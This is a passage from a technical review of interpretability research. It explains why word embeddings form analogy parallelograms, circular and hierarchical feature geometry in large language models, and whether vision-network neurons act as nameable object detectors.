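| Male to female | actor : actress | 25% |
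| Exact synonyms | sofa : couch | 16% |
| Animal to its sound | dog : bark | 3% |
| Noun to "-less" | life : lifeless | 0% |

The offset method correctly answered only a quarter of the analogies about gender, the standard example of a direction in an embedding. This low accuracy doesn't prove that the embedding lacks the relation. Nissim and colleagues note that the method misses regularities that embeddings contain, so the information may be present in some other form.

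Parallelograms also don't fully account for how people understand analogies. In *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) compared them with people's judgements of how similar two relations are, and found a closer match for some relations than for others. Chen and colleagues argue that the geometry of vector spaces is partly responsible for the mismatch.

### A better test of the same claim

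The claim that embeddings encode relations as offsets could be true even if the analogy test is flawed. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, accept most of the criticisms of the test but argue that critics had not separated it from this claim.

Their algebra explains why the question words win so often. Suppose all word vectors have length 1. Let b be "king", b* "queen", o₁ the offset from "man" to "woman", and o₂ the offset from "king" to "queen". The point b + o₁ is closer to "queen" than to "king" only if

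o₁ · o₂ > 1 − b · b*.

The squared length of o₂ is 2(1 − b · b*), so the right-hand side is half of that. If the two offsets are equally long, the condition holds only when the cosine between them is above 0.5, which means an angle of less than 60 degrees. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions have a cosine close to 0. Offsets can therefore be far closer to parallel than random directions are and still fail the test when the program allows the question words as answers.

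Fournier and colleagues found roughly this in Google's word2vec vectors. For inflections such as "follow" to "followed", two offsets of the same relation had an average cosine of 0.295, compared with 0.000 for pairs of random words. This may also explain why Mikolov and colleagues gained about 10 percentage points by averaging the offsets of ten word pairs. If any two offsets had a cosine of 0.295, the average of ten would have a cosine of about 0.49 with an eleventh.

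Parallel offsets alone do not show that an embedding encodes a relation. If countries form one cluster and capitals another, every offset from a country to a capital points roughly the same way, including the one from France to Beijing. Fournier and colleagues therefore shuffled the second words of each relation, for example pairing each country with the wrong capital, and compared the true offsets with the shuffled ones. Their pairing score is the probability that two true offsets are more parallel than two shuffled ones, so a score of 0.5 is chance level.

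| Type of relation in BATS | Average cosine, true pairs | Average cosine, shuffled pairs | Pairing score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inflection (follow : followed) | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derivation (same : sameness) | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic (Athens : Greece) | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Lexicographic (sofa : couch) | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

Fournier and colleagues conclude that embeddings capture linguistic regularities. The evidence is strong for inflection and fairly good for derivation. For encyclopedic relations, shuffling the pairs hardly changes the average cosine, so most of the parallelism comes from the clusters. But this group mixes capitals with animal sounds and other relations, and a few of them may do much better than the average.

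The new measure also changes which embeddings look best. Numberbatch, an embedding built from text and a database of general knowledge, scored 36% on the standard test's inflection questions, compared with 69% for word2vec. But its pairing score for inflection was 0.924, higher than word2vec's. The standard test can therefore underrate an embedding with more consistent offsets.

### Why text produces parallelograms

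Nothing in word2vec's loss mentions analogies. Most explanations start from the idea that the words around "king" differ from those around "queen" in the same way as the words around "man" differ from those around "woman". For any context word c, such as "dress", this means that

P(c | king) / P(c | queen) ≈ P(c | man) / P(c | woman).

Taking logarithms turns the ratios into differences of PMI:

PMI(king, c) − PMI(queen, c) ≈ PMI(man, c) − PMI(woman, c).

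If this held exactly for every context word, the four words' rows in the PMI matrix would form a perfect parallelogram. That still leaves open why the ratios should match, and why the parallelogram should remain when a program compresses rows with thousands of entries into a few hundred dimensions.

Arora and colleagues, whose drifting-topic model appeared in the previous section, answered the second question by assuming that word vectors spread evenly in all directions. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) object that this assumption implies that the PMI matrix has many identical eigenvalues, whereas the eigenvalues vary widely in Wikipedia text. Allen and Hospedales (2019) criticised a rival explanation for requiring the four words of an analogy to lie in one plane.

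Korchinski and colleagues start instead from psychological experiments in which people describe words by listing their attributes. In their model, a word is a list of d yes-or-no attributes, written as +1 or −1, and every possible combination is a word. Each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others. In the simplest version, each attribute has a strength s between 0 and 1. The model multiplies the rate at which two words would otherwise co-occur by 1 + s for each attribute on which they match and by 1 − s for each attribute on which they differ.

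Take a language with just two attributes, royal with a strength of 0.5 and female with a strength of 0.2. "King" and "queen" share the first value but not the second, so they co-occur 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times as often as chance predicts. Their PMI is log 1.2, or 0.18. The other values follow in the same way:

| Word | Royal | Female | PMI with king | with queen | with man | with woman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
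| king | +1 | −1 | 0.59 | 0.18 | −0.51 | −0.92 |
| queen | +1 | +1 | 0.18 | 0.59 | −0.92 | −0.51 |
| man | −1 | −1 | −0.51 | −0.92 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| woman | −1 | +1 | −0.92 | −0.51 | 0.18 | 0.59 |

Computing king − man + woman in the first PMI column gives 0.59 + 0.51 − 0.92 = 0.18, which is the entry for "queen". The same calculation gives the "queen" entries in the other three columns, apart from small rounding errors.

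The logarithm has turned a product of factors into a sum with one term for each attribute. If r is a word's royal value and f its female value, the PMI of words i and j in this example is

−0.16 + 0.55 rᵢrⱼ + 0.20 fᵢfⱼ.

Each term corresponds to an eigenvector of the matrix. The royal eigenvector is positive for "king" and "queen" and negative for "man" and "woman", and the female eigenvector follows the female values in the same way. The constant term adds the same amount for every pair and has no effect on differences between words. Using the two attribute eigenvectors as coordinates, and scaling each by the square root of its eigenvalue, gives

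- king = (0.74, −0.45)
- queen = (0.74, 0.45)
- man = (−0.74, −0.45)
- woman = (−0.74, 0.45).

Now king − man + woman is exactly (0.74, 0.45). With d attributes, the matrix needs at most d + 1 dimensions no matter how many words there are, so compressing it can leave the parallelogram intact. Korchinski and colleagues prove that analogies in their model are exact when the embeddings come from factorising PMI, regardless of how strong each attribute is.

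Factorising the co-occurrence ratio itself, without the logarithm, works less well. Multiplying out the factors for the example gives

(1 + 0.5 rᵢrⱼ)(1 + 0.2 fᵢfⱼ) = 1 + 0.5 rᵢrⱼ + 0.2 fᵢfⱼ + 0.1 (rᵢfᵢ)(rⱼfⱼ).

The last term adds an eigenvector for the *product* of royal and female, which is +1 for "queen" and "man" and −1 for "king" and "woman". On this axis, king − man + woman is −3, but "queen" is at +1. An embedding with few dimensions leaves the product out because its eigenvalue is small, and a larger embedding includes it. A third attribute with a strength of 0.05 would have an even smaller eigenvalue than the product, so any embedding large enough to capture all three attributes would also include the product.

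### Does real text behave like the model?

Korchinski and colleagues built embeddings from Wikipedia's co-occurrence counts for 10,000 words and tested them on Mikolov and colleagues' analogy questions. As the model predicts, embeddings built from the logarithm of the co-occurrence ratio did better than those built from the raw ratio. Accuracy with the logarithm rose with the number of dimensions and then levelled off.

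Real languages don't have a word for every combination of attributes, so the researchers also ran simulations with 12 attributes and only 15% of the possible words. This removed more than 97% of the matrix, and they added random noise to the remaining entries. Analogies still worked very well once the embedding had at least 12 dimensions.

The model also explains a surprising result from Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020). They removed word pairs that exemplify a relation, such as "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman", from the training text, and the analogies still worked. Korchinski and colleagues similarly set the Wikipedia matrix entries for such pairs to zero, and accuracy barely fell.

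The reason is that these pairs are a tiny part of the data. With eight attributes there are 256 words and 65,536 matrix entries, of which only 256 link words that differ in gender alone. The positions of "king" and "queen" depend mainly on how often each occurs with the other 254 words. So an embedding can place them on a common gender axis even without sentences that mention both. This is good evidence against the idea that word2vec only memorises related pairs.

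The model matches real text only loosely. Without noise, all its offsets for a relation point in the same direction and have a cosine of 1, whereas Fournier and colleagues measured 0.295 for inflection. Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that hierarchical attributes and words with several meanings don't fit their assumptions. The model also gives no reason to expect a shared direction for relations that change different attributes in different pairs. Going from "dog" to "bark" and from "cat" to "meow" may be such a case, which would fit the poor results for animal sounds.

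### What a parallelogram is evidence of

Of the five claims in the first section, analogies mainly support presence. Some relations in text, especially grammatical ones, correspond to approximately linear structure in the vectors. Much of that structure was already in the word co-occurrence counts. Factorising a PMI matrix produces analogies without training a neural network, so a gender direction in an embedding mainly reflects how people write.

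Analogies provide less evidence that the direction is selective. The test uses only words that someone has already paired by gender, such as "actor" and "actress". A direction could separate those pairs well and also give high values to "nurse" or "homemaker", or to words unrelated to gender. Testing for selectivity would require looking at the whole vocabulary.

None of these experiments tests whether the model uses the offsets, either, because researchers do the analogy arithmetic on the finished vectors and word2vec itself never performs it. The low scores on most BATS relations also count against coverage, at least if every relation is supposed to have a single offset.

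## Do deep language models keep and use the geometry of word embeddings?

Word2vec is shallow and gives each word a single vector, so its geometry is evidence about deep networks only if they share it. Large language models such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma start similarly, by splitting text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looking up a vector for each. A stack of layers then adjusts each vector using the tokens before it, so "bank" ends up with different vectors in "river bank" and "savings bank".

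The last step also resembles word2vec. The model has a second table with an output vector (or unembedding vector) for each token. If λ is the final vector for the text so far and γ(y) is the output vector of token y, the score or "logit" of y as the next token is the dot product λ · γ(y), and its probability is proportional to e^(λ · γ(y)). Unlike in word2vec, λ depends on the whole preceding text and comes out of many nonlinear layers.

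### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the informal idea that language models represent high-level concepts as directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three possible meanings of "linear". The first is that the offsets between word pairs that differ in the same concept are parallel, such as those from "man" to "woman" and from "king" to "queen". The second is that a linear probe can measure the concept. The third is that adding a vector can change the concept, so that the model completes "He is the" with "queen" instead of "king".

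Park and colleagues make the idea precise for concepts with two opposite values, such as male and female. They prove that a direction among the output vectors γ corresponds to linear probing, while a direction among the context vectors λ corresponds to steering. For example, the log odds of "queen" against "king" are λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)). Suppose this offset is (2, 0), and the offset from "actor" to "actress" is the same. Adding (1.5, 0) to λ then raises both log odds by 3, which multiplies the odds by about 20. When offsets are parallel, a single change to λ therefore shifts the odds for every pair, an effect that parallel offsets don't have in word2vec.

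The definition also requires the push to leave unrelated concepts unchanged. Suppose the offset from an English word to its French translation is (2, 2). Adding (1.5, 0) would then also make French 20 times as likely. Adding (1.5, −1.5) has the same effect on gender but none on language, since its dot product with (2, 2) is 0. So the direction that changes gender without changing language is different from the direction of the gender offset.

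Park and colleagues bring the two directions together by changing how they measure angles. As in word2vec, matched linear maps of the two sets of vectors can change these angles without affecting the probabilities. They choose a map that makes concepts that can vary independently perpendicular to each other, and call the resulting dot product the causal inner product. In experiments with LLaMA-2, they found concept directions that connect to both measuring and steering. But the choice of map is an extra assumption. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

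### Hierarchies, and a problem with averages

Many concepts, such as "animal", have no natural opposite. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extend the definition to these concepts by representing them as vectors with a definite length. Their theory predicts that the vector for a narrower concept equals the vector for the broader one plus a perpendicular vector. If "animal" is (1, 0, 0), then "bird" might be (1, 1, 0) and "fish" (1, 0, 1). Moving from "fish" to "bird" leaves the first coordinate unchanged, so the model should be as likely as before to produce a word for an animal. The researchers tested the theory on more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by "is-a" relations, and report that Gemma and LLaMA-3 fit it.

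*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the same right angles appear practically everywhere, even where they shouldn't. Simple averaging is enough to produce them. Suppose four unrelated words have perpendicular vectors of length 1, as random directions in a large space nearly are. If "animal" is the average of all four, (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), and "bird" is the average of the first two, (½, ½, 0, 0), then "bird" minus "animal" is (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), which is exactly perpendicular to "animal", although the four words have nothing in common. Park and colleagues' estimator is more elaborate than an average, but a convincing control would keep the nested sets and fill them with random words.

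Their method also covers only the output vectors and only concepts that fit in one token. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) study the layers between input and output and include names of several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth". In those layers, a linear map can predict the representation of a general concept from that of a more specific one. This property is weaker than perpendicular additions, but it holds in layers that word2vec lacks.

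### Features that need a plane

The stronger form of the hypothesis is that every feature lies along a single line. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) presents counterexamples from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and Mistral 7B. Both models arrange the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order, and do the same with the months.

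A circle can be described with two directions, so Engels and colleagues define when a two-dimensional feature is more than a pair of one-dimensional ones. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent, such as latitude and longitude, or into two parts that are never active together. A circle is irreducible because its horizontal position partly determines its vertical position, and most of its points have a nonzero value on both axes. Only the plane as a whole has an obvious name, "day of the week".

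These features are still linear in a broader sense, because they occupy a flat subspace and the model's activations can be a sum of such parts. They also seem to be rare, or at least hard to find. Engels and colleagues searched 1,000 groups of directions obtained from a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2. The groups for days of the week, months of the year, and years of the 20th century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively, on their measure of irreducibility. They say it is unclear why they didn't find more interpretable features.

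### Circles and maps from word counts

In the theory described earlier, word2vec's directions come from a matrix of co-occurrence statistics, M*, and its parallelograms come from words with yes-or-no attributes. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues extend this theory to continuous attributes, such as the time of year, in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026). They assume that how often two months co-occur, relative to chance, depends only on the time between them. This assumption, which they call translation symmetry, fits Wikipedia's word counts well.

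The eigenvectors of such a matrix are waves. Take the four seasons, and suppose that the M* entry is 1 for a season with itself, 0.1 for neighbouring seasons and −0.6 for opposite ones. The two largest eigenvalues are then both 1.6. One eigenvector is positive for winter, negative for summer and zero for the others, and the second does the same for spring and autumn. Scaling each by the square root of its eigenvalue gives

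- winter = (0.89, 0)
- spring = (0, 0.89)
- summer = (−0.89, 0)
- autumn = (0, −0.89).

The seasons lie on a circle in the right order, although the calculation used only how strongly each pair is associated. With twelve months there are also faster waves, which complete two or more cycles a year. If the association falls off exponentially with time, the faster waves have smaller eigenvalues and appear as ripples on the circle. Years don't repeat, so they form an open curve. The names of US states vary in two dimensions, and their main eigenvectors are slow waves across the map. A weighted sum of enough waves can approximate a straight line, which also explains why a linear probe can recover a date or a latitude from a model's activations.

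Karkada and colleagues compared these predictions with embeddings from Wikipedia and with activations in Gemma 2 2B. They found similar circles for months, curves for years and patterns for states, though for the language model they made the comparison mostly by looking at plots. Gemma also has structure that the theory doesn't predict. It splits numbers into digits, so it gives similar vectors to 1735, 1835 and 1935. Its strongest pattern among the states separates one-token names from two-token names such as "New York", and the researchers left that pattern out of their plot. The word embedding for "may" mixes the month with the verb, but Gemma can use context from the prompt to pick out the month.

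To test where the circle comes from, Karkada and colleagues changed the statistics so that months co-occurred with each other exactly as often as chance predicts, and then built 1,000-dimensional embeddings. The months still formed a circle in the right order. Other words carry the same information, because "ski" appears more often near "December" and "beach" near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but number words, which have no season, were not. The analogy experiments that removed related pairs from the text showed the same kind of robustness.

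### A tree from word counts

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, apply the same reasoning to WordNet's "is-a" tree. They find that words closer together on the tree co-occur more often on average. The average M* entry falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words. The fitted value is about 0.57 for a word and its parent, 0.17 for two siblings, and 0.01 for "bird" and "flower".

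If the entries depended only on distance, swapping the two branches below any word would leave the matrix unchanged. Nava and Wyart prove that, for a regular tree, each eigenvector then either depends only on depth or contrasts the two branches below one word. They also prove that the leading contrast for a larger branch has an eigenvalue at least as large as that for a smaller one. For example, "organism" might split into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". With the fitted values, this tree's four largest eigenvalues are about 3.5, 2.7, 1.8 and 1.8. The first eigenvector has the same sign for all seven words. The second separates plants from animals, and the third and fourth separate flowers from trees and birds from fish.

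A model that keeps only the top eigenvectors would therefore learn broad categories before narrow ones. This hierarchy among features doesn't require a hierarchy of layers, since word2vec has none.

To test the prediction, the researchers sampled binary trees of 15 words from WordNet and measured how much the predicted leading eigenvectors overlapped with the actual ones. In word2vec-style embeddings and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B (an older model than Gemma 2 2B), the overlap was substantially higher than when they shuffled the words. This is good evidence of shared structure, but the test conditions were favourable to finding it. The researchers computed the embeddings directly from M* instead of training word2vec, and excluded ambiguous words and words that Gemma splits into several tokens. The output vectors are also the part of Gemma most like word2vec.

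Nava and Wyart also reproduce the perpendicular additions that Park and colleagues reported, using embeddings built only from their fitted curve. They conclude that the pattern need not reflect a mechanism specific to hierarchies. That seems right, but the averaging problem applies to both results. Their control assigns each concept the wrong parent, which breaks the nesting that produces right angles even for random words. They estimate each concept from its own random 70% of the words, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. The overlap test is better evidence because it doesn't average words into concepts.

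### Does the model compute with the circle?

If word counts alone can produce a circle of months, then finding one in a language model is not evidence for or against the model having a mechanism for calendar arithmetic. Later layers could still use the circle for arithmetic even if it arose for other reasons.

GPT-2 has this geometry but does not use it in this way. Engels and colleagues gave it 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar ones about months. It answered 8 of the day questions and 10 of the month questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing. Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143.

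They then intervened on the two better models. In a prompt about Monday, for example, they moved the vector for "Monday" to Friday's place on the circle, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. If the model gets the day from the circle, it should now answer as if the question were about Friday. In early layers this worked almost as well as replacing the whole vector with one from a real Friday prompt. At layer 8 of Mistral, the logit for the new day's answer was on average 2.58 higher than the logit for the original answer, which corresponds to odds of about 13 to 1. With the plane that the autoencoder had found without reference to this task, the difference was 2.01, or about 7 to 1.

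So these models can take the starting day from the circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows how Llama-3.1-8B does the addition. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. Small networks trained only on this kind of arithmetic instead turn the circle by the right number of steps.

Feucht and colleagues first located the addition by copying small parts of the activations from one prompt to another. Up to the middle of layer 18, copying the part that encodes the month made the model answer for the new month almost every time. After that layer's neurons had acted, this success rate fell by about 80 percentage points, and copying the part that encodes the answer worked instead. But probes could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. The model therefore seems to combine the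 month and the number before it arranges the answer on a circle.

They then copied activations between calendar questions and plain sums. Activations from "6+8=" made the model answer "February" to an unrelated question about months. Across months, weekdays and hours, such transfers gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time. In the other direction, activations from the August question made the model complete an unrelated sum with 14. This worked in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large, and the model never answered with a month. It also distinguished 9 from 21, which a model that only moved around a 12-step circle could not do, because both numbers correspond to September.

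The addition does use circles, but with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 20. On a circle of period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 8 is at 288. Adding these angles gives 504 degrees, or 144 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 4, the last digit of 14. The other circles give other facts about the sum, such as whether it is even. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these circles on plain sums and used them to steer the answers to calendar questions. The steering worked only with a scaling factor of 10, so it is weaker evidence about what the model does on ordinary inputs.

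Their ablations don't have this problem. They identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer, that write to the relevant directions.

| Neurons removed from layer 18 | Accuracy on plain sums |
| --- | --- |
| None | 95% |
| The 28 addition neurons | 24% |
| All except those 28 | 86% |

This is strong evidence that the model uses features that a person can describe, such as a neuron that activates when an even number plus an odd number gives an odd sum. But the geometry of the months suggested different features. The study covers one model and only questions that involve adding, so other models may do calendar arithmetic differently.

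### A ring or seven points?

If the days lie on a circle, the points between them may also have meaning. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Tuesday" shifts Tuesday's vector slightly towards Monday, and "very late" shifts it towards Wednesday. They took this as a sign that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the test with Llama-3.1-8B and added controls. Clock times moved the vectors by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the vectors about as far as clock times did.

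They then steered the model on prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and measured how its predicted hour changed. All three kinds of push were the same size.

| Direction of the push | Change in predicted hour |
| --- | --- |
| Along the circle, up to halfway to the next or previous day | less than 0.02 |
| Random direction perpendicular to the circle | less than 0.03 |
| Off the circle, from late towards early | −1.8 |
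| Off the circle, from early towards late | +1.1 |

The model has a direction for the time of day, and its output depends on that direction in the way the name suggests. But the direction is almost perpendicular to the circle of weekdays, so someone who inferred the circle's meaning from its shape would have steered the wrong feature.

Ordinary text doesn't fill the gaps between the days either. Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 web page excerpts, each ending in a day of the week, and found that the vectors for each day were widely scattered. Most of the scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together. They measured this shift by replacing the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six. After they subtracted it, the vectors formed seven separate clusters. Uncertainty about the day doesn't fill the gaps either. Prompts that were evenly split between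 two days mostly moved the vector from one day towards the centre of the circle, rather than around it towards the other day.

Early in the network, small pushes also had the least effect near the seven days and more effect between them, so steering at a steady speed around the circle changed the output in steps. Part of this pattern comes from the model's scores for the weekday names, and Gupta and colleagues caution that researchers don't yet fully understand what low sensitivity to these pushes means. There are only seven weekdays, so the result may not carry over to continuous concepts such as colour, which the paper leaves for future work.

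## Do single neurons in vision networks detect things a person can name?

Word2vec training doesn't favour any set of axes, so the individual coordinates of a word vector have no meaning a person can name. In many layers of an image classifier, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. This gives those layers a privileged basis and makes single neurons a more promising place to look for meaning. Early studies of single neurons reached opposite conclusions.

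### Objects that nobody labelled

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, studied a convolutional network trained to sort photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. Its 2.4 million training images were labeled with the scene but not with the objects in it. For each neuron, the researchers picked the 60 images that activated it most and isolated the region of each image that caused the activation. Crowd workers then named the common theme and marked the images that didn't fit it.

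In each layer, about 60% of neurons had a theme that fitted more than 75% of their images. Near the end of the network, many of these themes were objects. In one layer of 256 neurons, fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, with each lamp neuron responding to a particular type of lamp. Another 115 did not detect objects. The network had mostly learned to detect objects that help to tell scenes apart. The number of neurons for an object correlated at 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which that object was the best clue, but only at 0.54 with how common the object was.

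A year earlier, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had run a control that this study lacks. For *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they collected the images that gave the highest values for single neurons and for random directions in the same layer, using handwritten digits and then photographs. The two sets looked equally coherent to them, and they concluded that meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole, not in the neurons. If they were right, the crowd workers might have found themes in the top images for almost any direction.

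But Szegedy and colleagues judged the images by eye and gave no scores. Their labels are also so loose that they would fit many collections of digits. For example, they describe one neuron as sensitive to an upper round stroke or a lower straight stroke, and one random direction as sensitive to an upper straight stroke or a lower round stroke.

### Scoring every neuron against a list

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) developed an automatic score for how well a neuron matches a concept. They first merged several collections of images whose contents people had labelled, usually pixel by pixel. This gave them 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, parts, objects and scenes.

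They then ran every image through the network and recorded each neuron's activation at every position. For each neuron they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, which marks out a region in some of the images. The score compares this region with the region that people had labelled with the concept:

IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one region).

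IoU is short for "intersection over union", and the sums run over the whole dataset. Bau and colleagues call a neuron a detector for its highest-scoring concept if that score is above 0.04.

The IoU threshold of 0.04 is low. If the neuron's region and the concept's region each cover 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 77 pixels is enough, since 77/1,923 is just over 0.04. But the threshold is still well above chance, because two unrelated regions that each cover 0.5% of all pixels would have an IoU of about 0.0025. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

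They also checked the labels against human judgement, using a scene-trained version of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. People had already described each neuron from its top images, and the researchers kept the neurons whose descriptions other people accepted. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the paper, breaks these neurons down by type. The last column of the table gives the share of these neurons for which people also accepted the automatic label.

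| Layer | Neurons | With an accepted description | Colours and textures | Objects and parts | Automatic label accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 55 | 2 | 37% |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 98 | 22 | 56% |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 108 | 122 | 54% |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 91 | 144 | 59% |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 35 | 130 | 71% |

The shift from colours and textures to objects fits the textbook account of layers, although the counts don't show that the network builds the later features from the earlier ones. The counts are also some evidence that many neurons detect something a person can name, since people accepted a description for three quarters of the neurons in the fifth layer. But a description only had to fit most of the images that activated the neuron most strongly.

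The automatic score has a different weakness. A neuron scores low if the concept it responds to is not on the list of concepts, even if a person would find its meaning clear.

The training task also affects what neurons detect. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input contained no colour.

### Rotating the axes

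Bau and colleagues tested whether a random set of axes produces about as many detectors as the neurons do, as it should if Szegedy and colleagues were right. They applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons of AlexNet's fifth layer, so that each new axis was a mixture of all the neurons, and scored the new axes in the same way. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops.

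The rotation loses no information, since the next layer could undo it. In the longer paper, Zhou and colleagues also froze the early layers and retrained the later ones on rotated activations. The network reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% when they retrained it without the rotation. So a network doesn't need nameable neurons to classify well, although ordinary training produced them.

The experiment also suggests why the random directions had looked so meaningful. The top images for some of them, such as one that responded to heads, seemed highly consistent, but across the whole dataset these directions overlapped less with the concept than the best single neuron did. Someone who saw only the top images would have missed the difference.

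This is good evidence that neurons are better axes than random ones, at least in AlexNet. It doesn't show that they are the best axes, because a random rotation provides little evidence about carefully chosen directions. About a fifth of the detectors remained after the rotation, so the test would produce part of any such count even for directions with no special status.

### How good are the detectors?

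A neuron that matches a concept better than a random direction does can still be a poor detector of it. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied a version of the same method to VGG-16, a larger network trained on scenes. The 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object. One neuron responded to airplanes, although the training labels were only for scenes, such as "airfield" and "runway".

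The researchers tested this neuron on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, two of which are airplanes. A simple threshold on its activation gave a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, which is the average of the share of airplanes above the threshold and the share of other images below it. This is impressive for a network trained without the label, but the measure doesn't account for how rare airplanes are. If both shares were 85.6%, then in a set of 100,000 images spread evenly over the classes, the neuron would exceed the threshold for about 171 of the 200 airplanes and about 14,400 other images. Only about 1% of the images above the threshold would show airplanes.

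Gale, Martin and colleagues make this objection in detail in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020). They recorded the activations of more than 5,000 neurons in a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet, for all 721,536 images that the network classified correctly. Of the 60 images that most activate one neuron, 59 show monarch butterflies, so it looks like an excellent monarch detector. But those 59 are only 5% of the 1,241 monarch images in the data, and 72 monarch images don't activate the neuron at all.

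Lowering the threshold includes more monarchs but also far more other images. At the threshold that best balanced the two, roughly 99% of the images above it were not monarchs. This is partly because monarchs are rare among the images. Even if a detector caught 90% of the monarchs and rejected 90% of the other images, about 98% of the images it flagged would be false alarms. A stricter measure is the share of a class's images that activate a neuron more than any image outside the class does. The best neuron that Gale and colleagues found reached only 8%.

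Gale and colleagues also looked at the neurons with the highest Network Dissection scores for buses in three other networks. None had buses in at least 75% of its top 60 images, the threshold Zhou and colleagues set in 2014. However, the two tests measure different things, because Network Dissection compares regions within images, while Gale and colleagues used ImageNet's one label per image.

Gale and colleagues conclude that these networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers, the layers between input and output. They acknowledge that how selective a neuron must be to count as a detector is a matter of terminology. Their conclusion is fair if a detector must be able to identify an object on its own. It is weaker evidence about whether the neurons are meaningful, because the test covers only the classes in ImageNet. The butterfly neuron, for example, might respond to a pattern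 of orange and black, which a person could name but which also occurs on things other than monarchs.

### Images made to excite a neuron

Another way to study a neuron is to make an image for it. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, trace this method, called feature visualization, to work by Dumitru Erhan in 2009. If h(x) is the neuron's activation for an image x, the aim is to find

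x* = argmax h(x), among images with ‖x‖ = ρ.

The condition fixes the overall size of the pixel values, since otherwise the program might raise the activation just by making the image more intense. The program starts with a random image and calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the activation. It then changes every pixel slightly to increase the activation, and repeats both steps many times.

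The method can help to tell a fur detector from a dog detector, which photographs of dogs cannot do. Everything in an optimised image is there because it raised the neuron's activation or because of the constraints on the search. Without constraints, the search tends to find noisy patterns that excite the neuron but mean nothing to a person. Researchers therefore shift and rotate the image during the search, or limit the search to pictures from an image generator trained to produce realistic images. These steps make the images easier to interpret, but make it harder to know how much of the picture comes from the neuron.

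Gale and colleagues tested whether people can name what such images show. For each neuron, they generated 100 images and asked five or six people whether the images had an object, animal or place in common.

| Layer of AlexNet | Neurons for which at least 80% of people said yes |
| --- | --- |
| Fifth convolutional layer | 4.3% |
| First fully connected layer | 3.1% |
| Output layer | 59.3% |

The output neurons are a useful control, because each is trained to respond to one named class. The test still failed to find an object for about 40% of them, so it probably misses some meaningful neurons in the earlier layers too. It also counted neurons that respond to colours, shapes or textures as a "no". Even so, the gap between 4% and 59% is large, which fits the view that few neurons in the middle of this network respond to whole objects.

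Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether images optimised to activate a neuron help people predict its behaviour. People shown these images were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both experts and lay participants were more accurate, faster and more confident when they were instead shown ordinary photographs that strongly activated the neuron.

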